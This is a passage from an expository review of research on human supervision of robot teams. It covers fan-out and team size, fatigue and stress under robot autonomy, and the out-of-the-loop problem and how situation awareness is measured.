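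They managed this because the tasks were not fully independent. Any robot could collect any goal, so people spread the robots out, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. Goodrich and colleagues call this "zone defense". The second of their four experiments appears to be the same study, although they report 23 participants. They argue that designers should let operators change both each robot's level of autonomy and how they manage the whole team.

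Tasks that depend on each other can also add work, because somebody has to coordinate the robots. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* tested software that lets robots coordinate among themselves, which should free some of the operator's attention. According to Goodrich and colleagues, the results strongly favoured coordination by the robots over manual control.

Switching attention between robots also takes time. While a returning operator works out what a robot is doing, the robot's performance may keep falling. If this adds 5 seconds to each visit in the original example, the fan-out drops from 5 to 4. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, because mouse clicks show which drone a person has selected but not when they have understood its situation. Some methods for managing fleets still leave it out. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research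 on humanoid robots, describes one that directs human attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. The method assumes that supervisors can switch between robots immediately, and it ignores network delays.

Even without these problems, averages can make a team look more manageable than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed on four tasks while it collected training data. On the most demanding task, which involved a test tube, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of intervention. At that rate, ten robots would occupy one operator 30.8% of the time, and one operator could serve about 32 robots. On the easiest task, ten robots would occupy the operator only 8.5% of the time. But nobody ran ten robots together, and according to the paper, these averages put no limit on how many robots might need help at once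 or how long they would have to wait.

When several vehicles need help, how long they wait can depend on the kind of help the operator gives. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people remotely assisted automated vehicles that had stopped at road works. The average wait grew with the number of requests. At every number of requests, waits were shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory.

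### How well fan-out predicts the best team size

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared four ways of estimating fan-out with people's actual performance. Twelve participants used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for identifying something in a camera image. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

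People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but no more with eight than with six. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than smaller teams. The best size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

None of the four methods predicted this consistently. The basic formula gave a higher fan-out when the measurements came from larger robot teams, and only the figures from teams of six and eight led to an estimate in the right range. Interaction time hardly changed with team size, but neglect time increased greatly. People with two robots kept interfering whenever a robot seemed to behave oddly, while people with eight left the robots alone until they reached their goals. The larger teams also sent robots deeper into the maze, so each journey took longer. Adding waiting time made the estimates more consistent, but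 they were too low.

Neglect time therefore depends partly on the operator. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits it into the time a robot can manage by itself and the time the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the operator's estimate is, the further the number achieved falls below that limit. In the earlier example, if a robot can work alone for 60 seconds but an anxious operator returns after 30, that operator can look after three robots instead of five. An overconfident operator comes back too late and finds robots standing still. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models overestimated fan-out, and the paper's new model was more accurate.

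Studies differ on whether fan-out overestimates or underestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds, through mathematics and simulation, that the maximum team size is always equal to or higher than the fan-out, and depends on how much neglect and interaction times vary and on the order in which the operator serves the robots. People in experiments forget robots and misjudge them, which may explain why they manage fewer robots than the fan-out.

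The split suggests that raising a robot's level of autonomy will not help much unless the operator knows how long the robot can be left alone at that level. Each time the level changes, the operator has to learn a new neglect time.

### Commanding the team as a whole

In their third experiment, Goodrich and colleagues directly tested changes of autonomy in a team. Eleven people used three simulated robots to catch three opponents in a maze, and two robots had to be close to an opponent to catch it. Games of Tetris interrupted the participants at random, and they could not see or command the robots while playing.

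The simplest arrangement was teleoperation. In another, the operator could switch a robot to wandering or to following an opponent. In two others, the robots could also start wandering or following by themselves, and these two kept a robot in contact with an opponent most often. Teleoperation did worst. Being able to change the robots' behaviour also tended to shorten the game, although the paper reports no significance tests for this. One of the two best arrangements also let the operator move all the robots with one command. It produced fewer contacts than the other while people were attending to the robots, but many more during the interruptions, apparently because people spent their time making plans that would keep working without their attention.

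Valero Gomez, de la Puente and Hernando (2011), in *Impact of Two Adjustable-Autonomy Models*, also studied how variable autonomy affects how many robots one person can manage in exploration missions.

Controlling each robot in detail can make a team's plans worse. In the fourth experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 30 people planned routes for three robots that had to reach their targets together or in a set order while avoiding danger. One of the four displays let them change an individual robot's path on a map. The others showed arrival times, risk, or both. With the map, people reported the highest workload on the NASA-TLX and made significantly riskier plans. The map saved time only when some areas were off limits.

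Group commands make larger teams possible, but Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that they leave operators less able to observe and direct individual robots. In a study by Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, pairs of operators controlled 24 robots, either 12 each or as a shared pool. The pairs performed better when the robots planned their own paths, but showed signs of reduced situation awareness.

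### Fifteen drones and six pilots

In one of the most detailed recent tests of larger teams, *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) asked six experienced pilots to inspect a group of city buildings with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, spending seven minutes with each fleet size. The pilots saw a miniature model of the buildings and drones through a mixed-reality headset. They could let a drone inspect by itself, change its route, or fly it by hand, one drone at a time. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session to ask what the drones were doing, why any had stopped and how many were likely to stop soon.

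| Drones | Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Inspection points covered per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.17 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.83 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.33 | 32.1 |

Going from five drones to ten almost doubled the number of points covered, but the pilots knew much less about the state of their drones. With 15, each drone also achieved less. Part of that drop may have come from having too few points left to cover, since the 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 available. The averages are uncertain because there were only six pilots.

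Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones effectively. With more, the pilots tended to stop improving the routes and mostly responded to alerts. One said the priority with a large fleet was to keep the drones safe, and another said flying by hand was no longer worthwhile with 15. They could still use variable autonomy, but they had little attention left for it. Most of the professional pilots considered five drones realistic for real flights.

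## Does robot autonomy relieve stress and fatigue?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, rescue teams drove small robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center to look for victims. In their 2019 paper on mixed-initiative control, Chiou and colleagues attribute some of the operators' mistakes to cognitive fatigue, lack of sleep and limited information from the robots' sensors. They describe similar strain at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where plant workers drove robots for many hours in protective suits after brief training. They cite both cases as reasons to give robots more autonomy, but whether it would have helped depends on what tired the operators.

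### What tired the operators

Robot operators at the World Trade Center spent little time at the controls, so long hours of driving were not the source of their stress and fatigue. Murphy (2004), in *Trial by Fire*, reports that the rescuers called out robots eight times between 11 and 21 September but used them on only four of those shifts. The average run lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds, and the longest less than 25 minutes. On one 12-hour night shift, the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting. To reach a gap in the rubble, operators had to crawl over debris, cross beams and climb down ladders, and they often had to turn back for safety reasons.

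Driving the robots was stressful. The cameras gave no sense of depth and no view to the side, and a robot that flipped over could not right itself. When using the smallest robots, experienced operators spent about a tenth of their time adjusting the headlights, even though they knew the camera corrected for brightness automatically. They told the researchers they were trying anything to get a better view.

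Murphy considers missed human remains a more important error. One picture from a robot showed three sets of remains, but the rescuers who watched it on site, many of them repeatedly, identified only one. Firefighters in Florida noticed the others when they reviewed the tape. Murphy suggests that fatigue had impaired the rescuers' perception. This is plausible, but the Florida firefighters were also working without the pressure of a search. A self-driving robot would not have solved this problem, but software that highlighted suspicious parts of the image might have. Murphy thought that approach promising.

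The robots at Fukushima worked for long periods. The Los Angeles Times, in *Japan looks abroad for high-tech help at Fukushima plant* (2011), described journeys of several hours inside the reactor buildings. An operator who signed his blog S.H. wrote that a full battery easily lasted four hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's translation in *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*. He had to switch a game controller between driving the robot and moving its arm, even halfway up a staircase, where he used the arm to shift the robot's weight and stop it tipping over. Software that kept the robot balanced would have spared him the switching on the stairs.

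Most of his other complaints had little to do with driving. The protective clothing dulled his thinking, and he had to handle small parts through three or four layers of gloves. An official told him to ignore a radiation alarm that would not stop. He kept imagining what would have happened if he had left the plant five minutes later on the day of the tsunami. He drove a robot into Reactor 3 only about two weeks after taking up the job in late April, but his posts describe earlier training designed to resemble the real work, including opening a heavy steel door. He and his colleagues kept practising after the mission.

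Texas A&M University's *Flying drones during disasters may be dangerously fatiguing* (2019) reports that flights after two hurricanes and a volcanic eruption tired 16 experienced drone pilots much more than expected. The researchers recommended rest breaks and schedules like those of airline pilots. Murphy told the magazine Uncrewed Systems that a team has about 20 minutes to get its robot running, and that this pressure, combined with travel, long days and little sleep, causes high levels of cognitive fatigue. Robot autonomy can reduce the effort of driving, but it doesn't reduce the travel or the lost sleep.

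### How workload, stress and fatigue differ

Workload, stress and fatigue develop differently over time, though papers on variable autonomy tend to list them together, as if whatever reduced one would reduce the others. Workload changes with the task from moment to moment, rising when the robot enters a narrow passage and falling when it stops.

Stress depends on how people judge their situation. *Stress Propagation in Human-Robot Teams Based on Computational Logic Model* (Shmerko, Yanushkevich and colleagues, 2022) quotes a definition of team stress as a relationship with the environment that people see as exceeding their resources or endangering their well-being. This stress can start before the robot moves and continue after the operator's shift ends. An alarm can cause it without adding to the task.

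Fatigue builds up over minutes, hours or days, and an easier task does not immediately remove it. The psychologist Robert Hockey distinguishes two ways people respond when demands stay high and they have little control. They may keep up their performance through extra effort, which leaves them tense and tired, or they may lower their goals and disengage. Fatigue may therefore not show in performance, and an operator who is still driving well after three hours may be close to disengaging.

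In 2001, Desmond and Hancock divided fatigue caused by a task into two kinds. Active fatigue comes from "continuous and prolonged, task-related psychomotor adjustment", such as constant steering on a busy road. Passive fatigue comes from monitoring a system that requires few or no movements. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a review of research on drivers, adds a third kind, caused by lack of sleep, and notes that the time of day affects the other two.

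Robot autonomy should reduce active fatigue because it takes over the continuous adjustments the operator would otherwise make. But it also leaves the operator monitoring the robot, which can cause passive fatigue.

### Less work, but no less fatigue

An early experiment found that automation reduced workload but not fatigue. In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) had people track, manage resources and monitor several displays at the same time. When the computer did the tracking, participants reported less workload, managed resources better and monitored more accurately but more slowly. Their fatigue increased just as much as when they did the tracking themselves.

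In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013), Saxby, Matthews and colleagues tried to produce the two kinds of fatigue separately. They assigned 108 students to drives of 10, 30 or 50 minutes in a simulator. One group had to keep correcting for gusts of wind. In another, the car drove itself and participants only watched for a symbol signalling a failure, which never came. A control group drove normally.

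The researchers measured workload with the NASA-TLX. A second questionnaire, given before and after the drive, measured task engagement (energy, interest and concentration) and distress (tension, low mood and lack of confidence). The group in the automated car reported the lowest workload and lost the most engagement. Distress rose most in the gusty car, but those drivers ended up more engaged than people who drove normally. Engagement fell further in the 50-minute drives than in the 10-minute ones, but the rise in distress did not depend significantly on the length of the drive.

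In a second experiment, 168 students drove for 10 or 30 minutes under the same three arrangements. Everyone then drove manually on a calm, straight road for four minutes. After about two and a half minutes, a parked van pulled out in front of them. Only the people who had been in the automated car were slower to brake and steer, and they were more likely to crash. They kept to their lane as well as the others, so a supervisor watching their ordinary driving would not have seen the problem coming.

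Some of the delay may have come from the participants readjusting to the controls, although they had been driving for more than two minutes. They were young students in a simulator, with nothing at stake. Even so, the results count against the simple argument that autonomy reduces fatigue because it reduces workload, since the condition with the least work left people least alert.

The distress scores also raise doubts about the claim that autonomy relieves stress. Automated driving caused less distress than driving in wind gusts, but not significantly less than normal driving in either experiment. Autonomy may relieve stress when the manual task is hard to control and make little difference otherwise. Shmerko and colleagues cite research on surveillance and reconnaissance in which higher levels of autonomy lowered both stress and workload, but they contributed a mathematical model of how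 stress spreads through a team and did not test this claim themselves.

Autonomy can even cause stress in people near a moving robot. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (2025), a review, cites a study in which workers' stress rose as a robot moved closer and faster. Their stress did not rise when the robot was out of sight, as it usually is for a remote operator.

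Estimates of how soon passive fatigue appears vary. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) cites earlier work that found sleepiness, wandering thoughts and poorer vigilance after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, people's performance on a detection task began to decline at 40 minutes, and their brain activity changed at about the same time. Monotonous scenery lowered their mental workload further, so an operator may tire sooner when the robot is creeping along a bare tunnel than when it is in a cluttered room.

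### Watching for something that rarely happens

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention to a task in which important events are rare. It usually declines with time, and researchers disagree about why. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) describe two explanations in *Vigilance and Automation*. Hancock attributes the decline to the typical laboratory display, which bores people, takes away their sense of control, and may not resemble real workplaces. Joel Warm and his colleagues attribute it to the job itself, because automation moves the operator from acting to monitoring, however good the display is.

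If Hancock is right, designers could make a highly autonomous robot safe to supervise for hours by giving it a more interesting display. If Warm is right, the operator needs something to control, and occasionally lowering the robot's autonomy is one way to provide it. Experience with military drones gives Warm some support. Wohleber and colleagues describe these missions as often monotonous, with operators who become tired, bored and easily distracted.

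In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Their ability to sustain attention declined over the session, but their reaction times generally got shorter, so losing attention did not simply make them slower. This is a useful check on the driving experiments, in which the danger was a sudden event that left a second or two to respond.

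Interrupting bored operators with alerts may help some of them. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant did two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time, but may not suit people who could already concentrate for long periods.

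### What is known about robot operators

Supervising a car that one is sitting in differs from operating a distant robot, so studies of robot operators would be better evidence. Few of them last long enough. The experiments on workload and team size described earlier, together with a 1995 study of pilots, used trials of these lengths:

| Experiment | Length of one trial |
|---|---|
| Odoh and colleagues, robot arm | 1 minute |
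| Scallen and colleagues, flight tasks | 5 minutes |
| Xu and colleagues, drone fleets | 7 minutes |
| Crandall and Cummings, robot teams | 8 minutes |
| Wright and colleagues, convoy | 25 to 40 minutes |
| Cummings and Mitchell, drones | 30 minutes |

The study of pilots is the most relevant to variable autonomy. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, had the computer take over a tracking task and hand it back every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and they measured fatigue. But five-minute trials are too short for either kind of fatigue to develop much, even if participants do several in a row. Only the last two experiments in the table run long enough to match the durations at which driving studies detect passive fatigue.

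Recent studies often treat fatigue as a nuisance to control for. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), participants operated extra robotic limbs in virtual reality and filled in a fatigue scale each day. The researchers began each session with five minutes of calming music and offered breaks to keep fatigue low. They saw no obvious decline in performance over time but did not analyse the effects of fatigue separately.

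*From Canada to Japan* (2025) found a low overall workload among people teleoperating robots, including one on another continent. Mental demand was about 15% higher in the second session than in the first. The researchers suggest that people might tire over longer periods and need breaks, but this is a guess based on one workload scale, and the others did not change significantly.

In the short trials run by Liang and colleagues, a computer sometimes moved one of two robot arms. The assisted groups at first reported more physical fatigue than the group without assistance. Everyone operated the arms while standing and holding a pair of handles, so assistance did not let them rest.

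Some remedies for physical fatigue don't require changing the robot's level of autonomy. In remote ultrasound, a physician moves a device by hand and feels the force with which a distant robot presses the probe against the patient. *Impact of Force Scaling on Physician Fatigue in a Bilateral Tele-Ultrasound System* examines whether returning only part of that force reduces fatigue, although it makes the sensation less realistic. Reducing the force leaves the physician in full control. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had directly and objectively assessed the operator's fatigue during such examinations.

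In *An Evaluation of Sleepiness, Performance, and Workload Among Operators*, Glaros, Carvalho and Flynn-Evans (2021) studied longer work by simulating shifts of remote robot operation on the Moon. They recommend limiting shift length to reduce sleepiness. People who worked during the day, when there were more distractions, felt a higher workload, so a quiet night shift can be less demanding even though it comes at a worse time for sleep.

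Researchers have studied robot operators who are short of sleep, as at the World Trade Center, because astronauts and flight controllers face the same situation. TRACLabs' *Automation Countermeasures for Fatigue* describes a project on sleep-deprived people who supervise a remote robot. A completed trial sponsored by Brigham and Women's Hospital aimed to develop and test automation that adapts to the effects of sleep loss. MedPath lists the trial's target as 22 participants.

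*Can robotic assistance mitigate the negative impact of sleep deprivation* offers limited evidence on whether robots help people who have slept badly perform microsurgery. Participants stitched by hand and with a robot's assistance. After poor sleep, they found stitching by hand more frustrating and more demanding, mentally and physically. With the robot, sleep made no significant difference to their ratings. However, they generally found the robot more demanding than stitching by hand, and none had used one for surgery before, so the difficulty of learning it may have hidden any effect of sleep. High stress was associated with higher mental demand under both methods.

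Autonomy can also move the tiring work to another part of the job. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes naval operators who launch autonomous underwater vehicles, monitor them while they survey the seabed, and then search the data for threats. The operators may have been awake for many hours by the time they begin this visual search.

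### Keeping demand in a middle range

If too much work causes one kind of fatigue and too little causes another, the robot could do more when the operator is overloaded and give some work back when the operator is bored. Chiou and colleagues describe two earlier designs that would adjust autonomy in this way. Bruemmer and others' design would look for signs of trouble in how often the operator gives commands and how many of them are dangerous. Adams and others' design would change who is in control when it detected boredom, stress or drowsiness. Chiou and colleagues call the first design theoretical. Their own switching software monitors progress on the task rather than the operator's state.

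A system like this would first have to measure demand while the operator works. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) varied how often new tasks began in a simulated supervisor's job to create underload, normal load and overload. It estimated the different components of workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, eye movements, pupil size, speech, background noise and muscle activity. All of this can be measured in a laboratory, but it would have been much harder to measure at Fukushima, where an operator wore a mask and several pairs of gloves.

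The system would also have to distinguish between states that look alike. According to the construction review, skin conductance increases with both mental load and stress. A robot that mistook stress for overload might take control from an operator who was coping well with the driving but frightened by a radiation alarm. Engagement is also hard to measure. *Beyond Task Performance* (2025) used heart-rate variability to predict how absorbed participants felt while working with a robot and a cordless drill, and the predictions were right about 61% of the time.

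Misidentifying the kind of fatigue matters because different kinds call for opposite responses. Saxby and colleagues note that reducing workload may help only with active fatigue. An operator who has steered through rubble for two hours needs the robot to take over, but the same operator may need to steer for a while after two hours of watching it drive. Someone who has not slept may be unfit to steer or monitor the robot and need a replacement. A momentary measure of workload cannot distinguish these cases, so the system would need a record of what the operator has been doing and for how long.

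It would also need to act early. In the driving experiment, people who switched from the automated car to manual driving had not regained their alertness after more than two minutes at the wheel. A robot that returns control only in an emergency will therefore hand it to someone who is slow to respond. Short periods of manual work beforehand might prevent this, provided a person can safely drive the robot in that environment.

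Operators could instead manage their own workload. In the experiment by Harris and colleagues, people with seven hours of training switched between manual and automatic tracking when they were free to choose, and performed better than when they had only one mode. This doesn't show that they were less fatigued. Tired people often know that they are impaired and adapt to it, which favours leaving the choice to them, but they can also misjudge an easy task. In a simulator study that Saxby and colleagues cite, fatigued drivers steered worse on straight roads but not on bends, apparently because they thought the straight sections needed little effort. A tired operator might similarly leave the robot at its highest level of autonomy when driving it for a while would help most.

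## Does robot autonomy compensate for lost situation awareness, or cause the loss?

Operators lose situation awareness either because they get too little information from a distant robot, or because they stop following what it does even though everything they need is on the screen. Autonomy can keep a robot safe while its operator has a poor view, but it also makes operators more likely to stop following events, so they struggle when they have to take over.

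### What a remote operator cannot see

A person standing beside a robot can look around, judge distances and hear a wheel slip. A remote operator usually sees a narrow camera view with little sense of depth. Because the camera tilts with the robot, steep ground can look level. The video may also lag, freeze or cut out.

For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), Senaratne, Tian and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots, in jobs from apple picking to mine inspection. Several had operated robots at a mock disaster site, where one robot was slowly climbing a rocky slope by itself when the operators took over and forced it upwards. They could not judge the terrain from their screen, and the robot rolled over and broke the drone it was carrying. At a mock nuclear accident, another operator misjudged depth while guiding a robot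 to open a door and made several useless movements.

The accident on the slope illustrates a problem with variable autonomy. The operators lowered the robot's autonomy because it seemed to be struggling, but they knew too little about the ground to control it any better.

Half of the 16 interviewees said that unreliable or delayed communication reduced their awareness. One drone operator described this awareness as "null and void" when the link failed. The robot then has to operate without human control, however skilled its operator is. Fourteen of the interviewees worked in robotics research or engineering, so they probably understood their machines better than most operators would.

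### What onboard sensing can replace

A laser scanner on the robot measures the distance to nearby surfaces many times a second. Software marks these surfaces on a small map and compares them with the robot's intended movement. If the robot is about to hit something, the software slows it, stops it or steers it around the obstacle. This all runs on the robot, so it works just as quickly when the video is late and continues when the link fails. Of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, the software handles part of perception, because it detects the nearest obstacles, and part of projection, because it predicts collisions in the next few seconds.

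None of this improves the operator's own awareness. If the robot stops in front of a pipe outside the camera's view, the operator can't tell whether it has detected an obstacle, lost its position or broken down, and each problem needs a different response. One interviewee made aircraft parts alongside a robot that sometimes stood still while it planned its next movement. The interviewee thought it had broken, intervened, and disrupted the work.

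Onboard sensing can also fail in the conditions that make it hard for people to see. In another case from the interviews, dust kept triggering a drone's collision avoidance, so the drone could hardly move. Its operators switched the function off, and the drone ran into an object that they had not distinguished from the dust. Other operators spent too long attending to another machine while their robots drove themselves, and one robot ended up on a train track and another in a concrete ditch.

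Autonomy therefore compensates for a poor view only when the robot's sensors and software can handle the hazard. A person still has to recognise when the robot cannot handle it, which is difficult after watching for a long time.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People find it hard to take over from automation that they have only been watching. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, where the "loop" is the cycle of acting, seeing the result and correcting it. For example, if a robot has been inspecting a tunnel by itself for an hour and its navigation software can no longer determine its position, the operator will find it hard to take over for several reasons.

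An operator who watches a robot drive itself processes information passively. They can recognise every image without predicting anything, whereas an operator who steers has to predict what each command will do and soon finds out whether the prediction was right. The operator who only watches may remember a fork in the tunnel but not which branch the robot took.

The operator has also become complacent. After the robot has gone an hour without a mistake, it seems reasonable to check it less often and do something else. The autonomy was partly meant to allow this, but the operator may then notice the problem late. Even operators who try to keep watching tend to lose vigilance over time.

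Automation also changes the feedback operators receive. When driving with a joystick, they might notice that the robot responds sluggishly because one track is slipping. Navigation software can correct for the slipping without alerting the operator, so the robot appears to drive normally until the correction fails.

Over weeks and months, the operator's driving skill fades. When the software meets conditions too difficult for it and fails, the operator, who rarely drives, has to take over in those conditions.

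The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this predicament in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate most of the work and leave operators with the tiring job of monitoring and the tasks designers do not know how to automate. Operators then get little practice in the skills they need for rare but crucial interventions. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training than before, even though automation seems to make their job easier.

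Making the automation more reliable does not solve the problem and may make it worse. If a robot often gets stuck, its operator has to keep up with events. The more a machine does, and the more reliably it does it, the less likely its human supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum.

The more reliable robot can still be the better choice. If new software cuts failures from ten per shift to two, but each takes four minutes to fix instead of one, the total time lost falls from ten minutes to eight. The change is much less attractive if the robot is likely to fall down a shaft during a four-minute delay.

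Operators can also lose awareness because they trust a robot too little. Some of the people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed said that operators "babysit" a robot unnecessarily and lose track of the rest of the mission. Other interviewees had become overconfident and missed things they should have noticed. An accurate idea of what the robot can do helps, because it lets operators decide where to look.

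### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, and their methods measure different parts of it. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops a simulated mission, blanks the screen and asks the operator about the situation, then compares the answers with what was really happening (Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues, 2017, *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*). The questions can cover all three of Endsley's levels. For example, the experimenter might ask where a robot is, why it has stopped, and whether its battery will last until it returns.

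SAGAT tests what people know about the situation instead of asking them to rate their own awareness. But it requires pausing the task to ask questions, which isn't possible in a real rescue, and a question about the robot's battery may prompt people to watch the battery for the rest of the trial.

Self-ratings are easier to collect. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants answer questions after a trial about the demands on their attention, the attention they had available and how well they understood the situation. But people cannot report what they failed to notice, so an operator who never saw a ditch may still rate their own awareness as excellent.

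Researchers can also infer awareness from performance, for example by timing the operator's response to a planned event during a mission or counting how many objects the operator finds. These measures are closer to what matters in practice, but they may also reflect factors other than awareness, such as clumsy controls that slow a response or a loud alarm that speeds it up. A secondary task can show that the operator has spare attention, but not whether the operator uses any of it to follow the robot.

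All of these methods can miss changes within a mission. Senaratne and colleagues argue that the most suitable existing measure is the delay between a robot needing help and its operator realising it. Cummings and Mitchell similarly timed how long drones waited for an operator who had not noticed they needed help.

One experiment can show both better and worse awareness because the methods measure different things. Automation may free people to learn more about the whole scene, so they answer more questions correctly when the experimenter pauses the simulation. But the same people may be slower to notice when the automation fails.

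### Two experiments on losing the loop

Endsley and Esin Kiris published one of the first direct tests of the out-of-the-loop problem in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored knowledge. The system had five levels of control, from lowest to highest: it gave no help, recommended an option, acted with the person's agreement, acted unless the person objected, or did everything. The system then failed, and participants had to decide on their own.

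People who had worked with more automation had poorer situation awareness and took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness was smaller when people had kept more control. Those who had worked with more automation perceived the information about as well as the others but understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. If they are right, a better camera would not have helped these people much.

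In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and David Kaber divided a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning these functions to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people worked at various levels in a simulation, and the automation failed several times.

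Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. When it failed, people who had not been doing so themselves recovered less well. This complicates the advice from Prewett and colleagues to let people choose actions and machines carry them out. That division of work is usual in variable autonomy, where the operator picks a destination and the robot drives there.

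Automation did not always reduce awareness. When the computer selected the option, participants reported less workload and had better situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. They may have used the time they saved to study the situation. Later experiments suggest that this benefit disappears when people have a competing task, as robot operators often do.

### What 18 experiments found together

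In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation in aviation, process control and other fields. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more within one function, or if it also takes over later functions, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result. They treated results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and 0 if there is no relationship.

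| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to improve performance while it worked and worsen performance when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying he used as the title of a talk, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021).

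Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, but did not change in four and rose in two. The average effect was only just significant (p = 0.049) in a one-sided test. The team also counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of poor awareness. That makes it harder to use the awareness results to explain why people performed badly after the automation failed.

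Two of the five experiments in which awareness fell are especially relevant because they involved remotely controlled robots. Kaber, Onal and Endsley ran one. In the other, Li, Wickens and colleagues studied people who controlled a simulated robot arm. Each increase in automation that made a significant difference improved performance in normal operation and reduced both workload and awareness.

Onnasch's team also looked for the point at which the losses become serious. Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose actions. In these, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. This suggests that people who may have to take over should keep making some of the decisions. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from the team's own group.

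Designers also cannot use the rankings to predict how many seconds an operator will lose, and a small experiment that misses a real effect counts as evidence of no relationship. A single correlation does not show differences between particular levels of automation. For example, Endsley and Kaber found less workload when the computer selected the option, yet the meta-analysis lists their experiment as one of two in which workload rose with automation.

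### Does the effect apply to experts?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of this evidence comes from students doing simple tasks in laboratories. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that automation affected it. Only one of the four measured performance after a failure, and it also found no effect. Small samples, such as the one in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, may explain some of these results.

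*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then reported an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. They worked without automation or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Workload did not fall, and the crews dealt with failures equally well at every level.

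Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system meant to help the crews kept working, and a system that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to one.

A robot can have both kinds of problem. If rubble jams a wheel while the navigation software works properly, the fault resembles the stuck valve. If the software loses the robot's position and keeps driving, the automation itself has failed. The nuclear experiment is useful evidence about the jammed wheel but much weaker evidence about the lost position.

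Another objection concerns how Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. After each scenario, crew members judged how important various plant measurements had been. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. By the end of a scenario, the crew may also have worked out what had confused them earlier. Pausing the simulation during the fault to question them might have given a different result.

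The remaining objections are that eight crews may be too few to detect an effect, that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that the researchers gave too little weight to the crews' opinions. Crew members reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation. They were experienced professionals judging their own work, so their concern deserves attention even though their measured performance did not suffer. But self-ratings are not the best measure of awareness, and people can feel detached from a task and still do it well.

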